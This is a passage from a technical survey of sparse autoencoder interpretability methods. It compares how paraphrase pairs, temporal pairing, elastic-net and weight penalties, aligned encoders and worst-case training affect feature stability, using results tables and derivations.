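| Rank stabilization | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |
| Change | +0.065 | +0.055 | +0.010 |

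Retention rose by 6.5 points on true paraphrases and by 5.5 points on unrelated text. The 1-point difference is small compared with the standard errors of the four rates, which range from 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore looks like a general increase in how readily these features fire. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two retention rates is essentially unchanged. They also say false positives on unrelated text stay low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.507.

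A different calculation gives a more favorable result. If some features fire on any text and only the rest can respond to meaning, the share of the rest that stays active under a true paraphrase is the difference between the paraphrase and unrelated rates, divided by one minus the unrelated rate. This share rises from 43% to 50%. The increase may be a real gain, but the calculation assumes that features divide cleanly into these two kinds.

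The high rate on unrelated texts is surprising, because these features fire on at most 5% of activations. The likely reason is that Huang and colleagues average the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector for each text, in both the paired training and the evaluation. The SAE otherwise learns to reconstruct the activations of single tokens, so an average is an unusual input. Averages from different texts probably resemble one another more than single-token activations do, so they may activate many of the same features.

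Averaging over tokens makes it possible to compare a text with its paraphrase even though their tokens don't line up. But someone who uses an SAE to monitor a model usually reads features at particular tokens, and the experiment doesn't show that features became steadier there. The training set had only about 147 pairs, which is very few for an SAE with 12,288 features to learn how each feature's concept can be reworded. A general adjustment to averaged inputs would be easier to learn from so little data.

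Results on other models were weaker. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity was already high but rose from 0.929 to 0.946, removing about a quarter of the dropouts. On Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.647 to 0.639 despite having more room to improve. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fewer near-ties in the Gemma SAEs (about 18%, against 54% for GPT-2). If so, the method helps only where crowding at the cutoff causes the dropouts.

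Even when training makes two versions of a text share more features, those features may not have the same function in both. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with translations instead of paraphrases. They had five language models solve the same maths problems in six languages, and added a contrastive term that pulls together the codes of any two tokens from the same problem. In two Qwen models, the proportion of active features that two languages shared rose from 11–62% to 16–69%, depending on the layer.

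They then swapped the values of the shared features between languages while the model was running. If the features play the same role in both languages, the swap should barely change the model's next prediction. Per shared feature, swaps were less disruptive with contrastive SAEs than with ordinary ones at all 25 Qwen layers tested, but at only 7 of 17 layers in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma. In Gemma, ordinary SAEs already shared 87 to 96% of their features across languages, and the extra training only made the swaps more disruptive. Greater overlap between codes is therefore weak evidence that the features have become more useful.

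### Neighbouring tokens as pairs

Paraphrases cost money to generate and check, whereas every text already contains tokens that share a topic. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, pair each token with the one before it. They reserve the first 20% of the features for high-level information, such as the subject of a passage, which should change slowly. The rest can follow details such as grammar and word choice. The loss for token $t$ is

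$$\|h_t-\hat{h}_t^{high}\|^2 + \|h_t-\hat{h}_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{contr},$$

where $\hat{h}_t^{high}$ uses only the high-level features. The first two terms are those of a Matryoshka SAE with two groups. The third is a contrastive loss on the high-level features, which treats neighbouring tokens as matches and tokens from elsewhere in the batch as negatives. Bhalla and colleagues include the negatives to prevent the high-level features from becoming constant.

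The smoothness metric is the average, over active features, of each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens relative to how far the activation moved. Lower values mean steadier features.

| Model and SAE | High-level features | Low-level features | All features | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 95% |
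| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | – | – | 0.13 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | – | – | 0.13 | 76% |

The high-level features became 25 to 33% smoother than those of the Matryoshka SAE, while explained variance fell by at most one percentage point. But the low-level features became less smooth, and the average over all features hardly changed. The method mostly separates stable features from unstable ones, which helps someone who only needs the high-level features but doesn't make the code as a whole more stable. Training also needs a second set of activations for every batch, so batches must be smaller to fit in the same memory.

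Bhalla and colleagues also tried replacing the contrastive loss with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes. The features did not collapse. More of them stayed alive, and explained variance rose by a point. However, the high-level features were less smooth than those of an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, so the penalty failed for a reason other than collapse, perhaps because its weight was too low.

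The smoothness measure accounts for how far the activation moved, which most tests of edited text do not, but it covers only neighbouring tokens in unedited text. A feature could persist through a paragraph about biology and still vanish when someone rewrites that paragraph. A feature could also persist for too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some features kept firing after the subject had changed. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context, but a loss that rewards persistence could produce the same pattern.

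*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a Cross-Chunk SAE without an agreement term. The SAE encodes the average activation of one passage and predicts the average activation of the next passage in the same document. A constant code would predict only the overall average, so the prediction error itself discourages collapse. The paper measures a feature's persistence as the rate at which it fires on both of two neighbouring passages, minus the same rate for two passages from different documents. A feature that fires on everything therefore scores zero, a correction that raw sensitivity lacks.

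In a test closer to text editing, they also removed cue words from reasoning texts. Features from a related SAE, which reconstructs a passage's own average, still detected 66% of the cases in which the reasoning backtracked, while features from a Temporal SAE and a BatchTopK SAE detected less than 5%. This is only one task, but it suggests that smoothness from token to token doesn't guarantee stability when the wording changes. Because Wang and colleagues' SAEs work on whole passages, they can't be used to explain what the model represents at a particular token. The Cross-Chunk version also isn't trained to reconstruct its own input.

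### One feature for each concept across a batch

An SAE can also be inconsistent by using different features for the same concept in different texts. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, penalise this without needing any pairs of texts. For each feature $i$, their method finds the feature $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\big)$$

to the loss, averaged over all features. Here $Z_i$ is the list of feature $i$'s values across the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. Features with unrelated directions therefore incur almost no penalty.

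The penalty works because the Euclidean length of a list grows more slowly than the number of entries. Suppose a concept appears in eight activations with a value of 1 each time. If one feature represents all eight and a second represents none, their lengths sum to $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$. If each feature represents four, the sum is $\sqrt4+\sqrt4=4$. In both cases, an L1 penalty would be 8 and TopK would count one active feature per activation, so neither discourages the split.

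Unlike denoising, this also penalises near-duplicates that never fire together, such as those in the second toy SAE. If a text and its paraphrase were both in the batch, the penalty would rise if the SAE used one duplicate for the text and the other for the paraphrase. Merging the duplicates, or pointing them in different directions, would lower it.

Jin and colleagues aimed at feature absorption, and there the protection is partial. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a general concept that a more specific feature has taken over. Let $A$ be the sum of the general concept's squared values where it occurs alone, and $B$ the sum of the specific part's squared values where both occur. By their derivation, the penalty increases with $\alpha$ only when

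$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}.$$

The median ratio $A/B$ in their SAEs was about 82, which puts the limit at 0.10. Below this limit, the penalty slightly favours more absorption, so in this two-feature model it would leave about a tenth of the concept with the wrong feature. Of the absorbed pairs they checked, 88.1% were above their limit.

In BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, the penalty cut the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066, averaged over five training runs. The average similarity between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.33 to 0.10. Jin and colleagues did not test perturbed inputs. Their results show that a concept is more likely to keep its general feature across different texts, but not whether the feature stays active when a text is paraphrased.

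The penalty did little harm at the strength they chose. They scored reconstructions by their effect on the model's predictions, where 1 means no effect and 0 means as much damage as deleting the activation. On Gemma the score was 0.9621 without the penalty and 0.9628 with it. On Qwen3-8B it fell from 0.9889 to 0.9874, and on Llama 3 8B from 0.9860 to 0.9858. The share of dead features on Gemma rose from 0.06% to 0.90%. Doubling the penalty's strength lowered absorption further, to 0.043, but reduced the Gemma score to 0.952. Removing the weighting by similarity, so that the penalty also applied to features with unrelated directions, reduced the score to 0.844.

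## Penalties and constraints that stabilize the code

Most of the methods so far need extra inputs, either corrupted activations or related texts. Penalties and constraints on the SAE itself need neither, because they are meant to make it less sensitive to any shift in its input. This approach has the strongest mathematical guarantees, but the best one applies to an ideal code that the encoder only approximates. The experiments mostly measured dead features and stability across random seeds, so they don't show whether the features remain stable when someone edits the text.

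### Penalizing the encoder's slope

The oldest penalty of this kind comes from Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*. Their contractive autoencoder penalizes how fast the code changes with the input. In the notation used for SAEs, the loss is

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,\|J_z\|_F^2, \qquad \|J_z\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_j}\right)^2.$$

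Training on noisy inputs implicitly adds a similar penalty, but on the slope of the reconstruction. Rifai and colleagues argued for penalizing the slope of the code when the features themselves will be used, because a stable reconstruction only partly ensures a stable code.

The reconstruction term rules out a constant code, but the encoder could still shrink its outputs while the decoder scales them back up. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by making the encoder and decoder share their weights. Fixing the length of an SAE's decoder directions has the same effect.

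Their autoencoders used sigmoid units, whose outputs run smoothly from 0 to 1. For these, *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction* (2017) gives the penalty as

$$\sum_i \big(z_i(1-z_i)\big)^2\,\|w_i\|^2.$$

The first factor is close to zero when a unit is firmly on or firmly off, so the penalty rewards units for staying away from the middle. A ReLU has a slope of one when a feature is active and zero when it isn't, so for an SAE the penalty becomes

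$$\|J_z\|_F^2 = \sum_{i\in A}\|w_i\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the active set. The margin no longer matters. A feature that barely clears the cutoff costs as much as one far above it.

If the encoder rows have length one, the penalty is the number of active features. In a TopK SAE whose $k$ selected features are all active, it equals $k$ for every activation, so training can't reduce it. In the second toy SAE, the penalty was 2 both before and after the swap, although the code moved 28 times as far as the activation.

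If the rows can have any length, averaging over the data gives $\sum_i p_i\|w_i\|^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of activations on which feature $i$ fires. This is weight decay scaled by how often each feature fires. It can reduce continuous changes in the code, which is useful in a ReLU SAE, but it can't remove the jumps in a TopK SAE's code.

### Why overlap makes the ideal code unstable

Chaudhry and colleagues aim at the code itself. They start from the Lasso, which finds the best sparse code for each activation, and ask how far that ideal code can move when the activation shifts. Their measure is the Hoffman constant, which limits how far the solution of a system of linear constraints can move when the constraints change. For a Lasso code with active set $A$, they say it scales as

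$$H_A \sim \frac{\|D_{A^c}^\top D_A\|}{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^\top D_A)},$$

where $D_A$ holds the directions of the active features and $D_{A^c}$ those of the inactive ones. The numerator measures the overlap between active and inactive features, which is what lets a change in one disturb the other. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of overlaps among the active features. It approaches zero when some combination of active features almost cancels out.

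The near-duplicates in the second toy SAE show why a small denominator is harmful. If both were active, the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.003. Moving one unit from feature 2 to feature 3 would change the code by 1.41 but the reconstruction by only 0.08. A tiny shift in the activation can therefore greatly change the best split between the two features.

Chaudhry and colleagues use this to explain dead features, which are their main concern. An encoder made of one linear layer and a ReLU would need very large weights to follow such a steep target. They argue that training instead pushes the scores of the troublesome features below zero, where a ReLU passes no gradient, and the features never recover. (They call the target discontinuous, which is too strong. When the Lasso has a unique solution, its code changes continuously, though it can change very fast.)

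### The adaptive elastic net

Their remedy adds two things to the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\tfrac12\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i \omega_i z_i + \lambda_2\|z\|^2\Big].$$

The squared penalty $\lambda_2\|z\|^2$ is the "elastic net" part, a standard way to stabilize regression when the variables are correlated. It adds $2\lambda_2$ to every eigenvalue in the denominator above, so the denominator can't reach zero.

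The weights $\omega_i$ are the adaptive part. Training keeps a running average $\bar z_i$ of each feature's value over recent batches and compares it with $\bar z_{ref}$, the mean of those averages over the most active features (the top 5% in the Llama experiments). The weight is

$$\omega_i = \left(\frac{\bar z_{ref}}{\bar z_i + \epsilon}\right)^{\gamma},$$

limited to between 0.01 and 10, with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. With $\gamma=0.5$, a feature whose average is a quarter of the reference gets a weight of 2, and one whose average is a hundredth of it gets the maximum of 10. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps, because otherwise a useful feature with an unlucky start would attract a heavy penalty and die.

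The weights affect the margins directly. In the ideal code, an inactive feature stays off as long as $d_i\cdot e \le \lambda_1\omega_i$, where $e$ is the unexplained part of the activation. A weight of 10 makes this threshold ten times as high as a weight of 1, so a rare feature with that weight is less likely to switch on by accident. It is also less likely to respond when its concept is faintly present, which is a drawback when searching for rare concepts.

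Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the ideal code has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$, so if the activation shifts by $\Delta h$, the ideal code shifts by some $\Delta z$ with $\|\Delta z\| \le \|\Delta h\|/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$.

1. Each ideal code satisfies an optimality condition that balances the reconstruction error against the two penalties. Subtract one condition from the other and take the dot product with $\Delta z$.
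2. The L1 penalty is convex, so it contributes a term that is never negative. Dropping it leaves
$$\|D\Delta z\|^2 + 2\lambda_2\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \|\Delta h\|\,\|D\Delta z\|.$$
3. For any number $a$, the quantity $a\|\Delta h\| - a^2$ is at most $\|\Delta h\|^2/4$. Setting $a = \|D\Delta z\|$ gives $2\lambda_2\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \|\Delta h\|^2/4$, and the bound follows.

The proof makes no assumptions about the dictionary, so it holds even when the dictionary contains exact duplicates. Sulam and colleagues' guarantee required both a gap and limited overlap.

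The constant in this bound is large, though. Chaudhry and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$ on Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a constant of about 35. If an activation has length 1, a shift of 0.01 could still move the ideal code by 0.35. (They rescale their activations to be longer, but this doesn't change the constant because it is a ratio.) Even the 28-fold jump in the second toy SAE would satisfy this bound.

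Tightening the bound requires raising $\lambda_2$. To guarantee that the code never moves further than the activation, $\lambda_2$ would have to be 0.125. This would multiply the value of a feature firing alone by $1/(1+2\lambda_2)$, a 20% reduction on top of the shrinkage from the L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues also warn that a large $\lambda_2$ spreads the code over many features, which makes it hard to interpret.

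The more basic limitation is that the bound covers the ideal code, while users read the encoder's output. The encoder is an ordinary ReLU layer, so its output can change by up to $\|W_{enc}\|$ times the change in its input, and no term in the loss restricts that norm. Under another theorem in the paper, the adaptive weights pick out the features that are real across the whole dataset, but the theorem doesn't cover which of them fire on a given text. In the limit it describes, the real features carry no L1 penalty.

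### What the elastic net costs

Chaudhry and colleagues compared their SAEs with TopK SAEs at roughly equal L0.

| Model and L0 | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net | Dead features, TopK | Dead features, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 68.0% | 63.2% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 76.0% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 12.0% | 3.1% |
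| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 50.5% | 19.9% | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 58.0% | 40.0% | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 65.6% | 46.9% | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The method lowers explained variance by four or five points on Pythia. On Llama, at an L0 near 32, the drop is 31 points, three fifths of what the TopK SAE recovered. An SAE that misses 80% of the variance is of little use for interpreting a model, though Chaudhry and colleagues describe the result as a different point on the same trade-off.

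The drop in dead features is also less impressive than it looks, because the TopK baselines had no auxiliary loss, the usual remedy for dead features. The paper attributes the drop to larger penalties on frequently active features, but its own formula gives those features smaller penalties.

Overlap between features, which causes the instability in their theory, didn't fall consistently. On Llama at an L0 near 32, the greatest overlap between any two features fell from 1.000 to 0.585, so the near-duplicates disappeared. On Pythia at the same L0, it fell only from 0.989 to 0.963, while the 90th percentile of their coherence measure rose from 0.329 to 0.628. The paper marks the higher figure as better for Pythia and the lower one as better for Llama.

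The paper addresses stability only through a theorem about an ideal code and measurements of the dictionary's geometry. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test perturbed inputs. Together with the global margin penalty that Huang and colleagues tried, the paper's results suggest that forcing a code to be stable for every input has substantial drawbacks.

### Shrinking the weights

A cheaper option is to penalize the weights and leave the code alone. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added

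$$\lambda_w\big(\|W_{enc}\|_p^p + \|W_{dec}\|_p^p\big)$$

to the loss, with $p=1$ for an L1 penalty or $p=2$ for L2. Their aim was seed stability. An overcomplete dictionary can fit the same activations in many ways, and a preference for small weights might lead different runs to the same solution. When the decoder directions have length one, the L2 penalty on the decoder is constant, so only the encoder feels it.

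The L2 penalty raised the fraction of live features shared between runs from under 2% to about 35% in TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-70M with three random seeds. A feature counted as shared between two runs only if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

About 90% of the features collapsed in the process. At $k=40$, 1,699 features survived in the regularized SAE. If 35% of those are shared, about 600 features are reproducible, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of reproducible features therefore roughly doubled, while their proportion rose more than tenfold because so many other features collapsed.

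The formula for the contractive penalty helps explain the collapse. L2 weight decay shrinks every encoder row with the same strength, but the reconstruction term counteracts it only when a feature fires, so decay outweighs reconstruction for rare features. A contractive penalty would shrink each row in proportion to how often its feature fires, and might preserve more of the rare ones.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 features and no penalty would learn much the same dictionary, but they left that comparison to future work. They also don't report explained variance for Pythia. Regularized SAEs are often among the best trade-offs in their benchmark plots, which include a measure of how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how much harm losing the features does.

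The penalty has one plausible benefit for edited text, which is less interference near the cutoff. At $k=320$, the average overlap between live features fell from 0.035 to 0.028, which should reduce that interference by about a fifth. At $k=40$, the overlap hardly changed (0.043 to 0.042). Neither SAE was tested on edited inputs.

### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

If an activation is exactly $a$ times the direction $d_i$, feature $i$ should have the value $a$. Without biases, this requires $w_i\cdot d_i = 1$. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that in standard SAEs this inner product clusters near 1 for many features and near zero for a substantial number of others. Features in the cluster near zero tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in another SAE.

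Their method forces the product to be 1 for every feature. Training adjusts a free vector $v_i$, and the encoder row is

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

Taking the dot product with $d_i$ confirms that the result is always 1. There is no penalty to tune.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than standard ones at the same L0, for dictionaries of 4,000 to 65,000 features. With alignment, dead features in the smallest ReLU SAEs fell from about 20% to nearly none. For TopK SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma, two runs with different seeds also learned more similar dictionaries, though Brzozowski and Chung show this only as a curve.

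The stricter rule $w_i = d_i$, known as weight tying, also reduced dead features but made reconstruction worse. This is probably because an aligned encoder row can still have a component at right angles to $d_i$ that cancels interference from other features, while tying removes that component.

The same freedom means alignment doesn't limit how strongly the encoder reacts to a shift. For directions of length one, it only ensures that each encoder row has length at least one. Both toy SAEs are perfectly aligned, and even tied, yet a small shift swapped their features.

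Brzozowski and Chung warn about how people measure seed stability. Archetypal SAEs, which keep every feature within the range of the training data, had appeared very stable across seeds. In separate work, Brzozowski and Chung traced this apparent stability to the runs' shared starting point, which came from the same clustering of the data.

### Penalizing overlap near the cutoff

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, want two training runs to agree on the codes as well as the dictionary. They make three changes to a TopK SAE. Features can take negative values, so one feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. The encoder refines its code over five steps instead of computing it in one. And the loss includes a penalty on overlap,

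$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j\in S}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2,$$

where $S$ contains the $2k$ features with the largest scores for an activation. The penalty is zero when the features in $S$ are all at right angles. It is a practical substitute for the restricted isometry condition in Sulam and colleagues' guarantee.

Because this penalty uses $2k$ features, it is more relevant to edited text than its purpose suggests. $S$ includes the $k$ features just below the cutoff, which are the most likely to become active when the text changes. The penalty therefore also applies to near-duplicates that alternate, which denoising does not cover. In the second toy SAE, $S$ contains all three features and the penalty is 0.66. Separating the duplicates would remove almost all of it.

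On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and $k=40$, the results were mixed. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched features from two runs. For a given activation, code agreement is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code agreement |
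|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Negative values helped most, but made the error 7% larger. The overlap penalty then lowered the agreement between codes. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty raised agreement from 0.524 to 0.585 with almost no change in the error.

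Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with a slower algorithm that searches for a good code for each input. With that algorithm, the penalty raised agreement on both models, from 0.398 to 0.472 on Pythia and from 0.374 to 0.386 on DINOv2. This suggests that the penalty improves the dictionary but that the ordinary encoder doesn't always benefit. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs.

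### The trade-off between seed stability and reconstruction

The same tension appears in the largest study of seed stability, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the initialization. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also applied this measure to other SAE types with 16,384 features.

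| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At an L0 near 60, moving from an L1 penalty to TopK raises explained variance by six points but lowers the share of stable features by 29 points. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, falls in between. JumpReLU balances explained variance and stability better. It matches the 90.2% explained variance of the TopK SAE with $k=80$, and its share of stable features is ten points higher, though it uses 13 more features per activation.

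This ranking isn't universal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data made from a known dictionary. When the SAEs had the right number of features, TopK with the right $k$ recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. In another test, where the SAE had twice as many features as the true dictionary, the learned features still matched the true ones at 0.95. However, different runs matched one another at only 0.77, because several learned features could represent the same true one. Nobody knows the right number of features for a language model. For TopK SAEs on real activations, they report an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs.

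The unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs matter less than one would expect from their number. They tend to fire on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them barely affects reconstruction. Their directions also fill nearly the same low-dimensional region in every run, though each run seems to divide that region differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided the trade-off by pooling features from several runs:

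1. Train several SAEs with different seeds and collect all their features.
2. Remove near-duplicates, using the same similarity threshold of 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature reappears across runs, and keep the 16,384 most reproducible.
4. Use these to initialize a new SAE, and train it briefly.

The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires extra computation to train several SAEs, although a modest number was enough. During the brief training, some features drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that a single training objective could achieve the same result without the extra computation.

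Pooling might help with edited text as well, since removing near-duplicates removes some of the pairs most likely to swap. They didn't test this.

### Why agreement between runs doesn't imply steadiness

The second toy SAE shows that an SAE can be stable across seeds but not under edits. If every training run learned exactly its three features, seed stability would be perfect, but a 1% shift would still replace feature 2 with feature 3 in every run.

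Song and colleagues' theory doesn't exclude this case. They show that TopK SAEs with near-perfect reconstruction and enough data must learn the same dictionary if no two codes with $k$ active features produce the same reconstruction. The toy dictionary meets this condition because its three directions are linearly independent. But the condition still allows two codes to produce nearly the same reconstruction, and then a small shift can swap two features.

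A code can also be steady without being stable across seeds. Suppose all activations have length 1 and lie in a plane, at angles between 40° and 50°. One run learns features at 20° and 70°, and another learns features at −30° and 120°. With $k=2$, both runs can reconstruct every activation perfectly, and both features are always active, so no edit can change the active set. Yet the closest features from the two runs are 50° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.64, too low to count as a match. The example is artificial, since features that always fire are useless, but it shows that a low seed stability score isn't evidence of flips.

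Even a fixed dictionary doesn't guarantee the same codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that with some dictionaries, two different encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features on some inputs. The table above shows a milder version of this problem in two ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia. Their dictionary similarity was 0.813, but their code agreement was 0.398, which means they shared only about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical activation.

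Stability across seeds may even conflict with stability under input edits. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs in a single run that a feature would reappear in others. The best predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours, which predicted seed stability with an AUROC of 0.816. More crowded features were more reproducible, which surprised the researchers. One of their explanations is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. But by the Hoffman argument, close neighbours also make it easier for a small shift to replace one feature with another. Near-duplicates were rare in these SAEs, so the effect could be small, and measuring it would require testing the same features across both seeds and edits.

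Lowering $k$ is the only change that appears to improve both. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer stable features as $k$ grew. Lim and colleagues found the same on Pythia-70M, where the share of stable features fell from 64% at $k=64$ to 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$, although most features in the last SAE rarely or never fired. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern for rare features under paraphrase. But lowering $k$ worsens reconstruction.

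## Training against the worst-case perturbation

Most of the penalties in the last section apply whether or not an activation is close to a flip. Worst-case training instead searches for the small change that most damages the current SAE, then trains the SAE to resist it. For changes to the activation, the search reduces to a formula that requires wider margins and smaller weights, and both have had significant drawbacks in experiments. Searching over changes to the text is more realistic but takes thousands of model evaluations per edited position. Searches of the preprint literature on 6 December 2026 found no SAE, transcoder or crosscoder trained this way on a language model, so the evidence comes from derivations and related fields.

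### The min-max objective

Let $\theta$ stand for all the SAE's weights and biases. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\|h-r(h)\|^2 + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(z(h),\,z(h+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $r(h)$ is the reconstruction, $z(h)$ is the code and $D$ measures how much two codes differ. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the SAE fixed and looks for the shift $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that changes the code most. The outer step holds that shift fixed and updates the weights to lower the total loss.

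The inner step could instead maximise the reconstruction error $\|h-r(h+\delta)\|^2$, which would be a worst-case version of denoising. Like ordinary denoising, this would barely penalise swaps between near-duplicates. In the second toy SAE, the worst shift of length 0.1 raises the squared error from 0.0009 to only about 0.025. An objective meant to keep features steady therefore has to compare codes or scores.

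The text version replaces the inner step with a search over edited texts $x'$ close to $x$. Training repeatedly runs the same maximisation that Li and colleagues used to measure fragility.

### Shifting the activation directly

Searching over activations takes little compute because each step runs only the SAE, without rerunning the language model. A few steps may be enough. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026), which uses a method of this kind for classifiers, reports that three gradient steps suffice to find its perturbations of hidden layers.

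The worst-case perturbation is harder to find for a TopK SAE. The gradient of the code reflects only smooth changes within the current active set, so it doesn't show when a latent just below the cutoff is about to replace an active one. The search has to use the scores computed before the TopK selection.

The larger concern is that the search may find a shift that no text can produce. The most damaging direction for two features is $w_j - w_i$, which depends only on the encoder. In the second toy SAE, this direction is the third coordinate. If real edits never moved that coordinate, training would reduce reconstruction accuracy to guard against a shift that never occurs.

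### What the worst case adds to the margin

Suppose that feature $i$ should stay ahead of feature $j$ by at least $\gamma$. A hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

$$\big[\gamma - (a_i-a_j)\big]_+.$$

By the earlier flip-distance calculation, a shift of length at most $\epsilon$ lowers the lead by at most $\epsilon\|w_i-w_j\|$. The hinge loss never decreases as the lead falls, so the shift that lowers the lead most also maximises the loss:

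$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big[\gamma-(a_i-a_j)-(w_i-w_j)\cdot\delta\big]_+ = \big[\gamma+\epsilon\|w_i-w_j\|-(a_i-a_j)\big]_+.$$

The worst-case perturbation raises the required margin from $\gamma$ to $\gamma+\epsilon\|w_i-w_j\|$, so there is no need to search for it. With $\gamma=0$, the loss is zero exactly when the flip distance is at least $\epsilon$.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu et al., 2019) proved a similar result for one-layer classifiers. It limited the change in each input coordinate instead of the total length of the change, so its formula adds $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The formula also applies to SAEs because their scores come from a single linear layer.

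The formula is exact for one pair of features. Adding up the losses for many pairs overstates the danger, because a single shift can't be the worst one for every pair at once. An SAE with 12,288 features and $k=128$ also has about 1.6 million pairs for each activation, each with one feature inside the top $k$ and one outside, so in practice training would have to concentrate on features near the cutoff.

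In the second toy SAE, $\epsilon=0.1$ requires feature 2 to lead feature 3 by 0.008. It leads by 0.004, so the loss with $\gamma=0$ is 0.004. Training can lower it in two ways:

- It can widen the lead, as a margin penalty does.
- It can bring the two encoder rows closer together, as a weight penalty tends to do.

The loss in the second option can fall without any gain in robustness. Shrinking all the encoder weights and biases together lowers the loss without changing any flip distance, although fixed-length decoder directions limit this. Making the rows of two features identical also brings the loss to zero when $\gamma=0$, even though the features are then tied. A positive $\gamma$ rules this out.

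Worst-case training on activations is therefore a margin penalty combined with a weight penalty, and it should have the drawbacks of both. Huang and colleagues' global margin penalty quadrupled the reconstruction error, and Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty left only about a tenth of the features alive. The combination might do less harm when $\epsilon$ is small, since it affects only pairs that a shift of that length could reorder.

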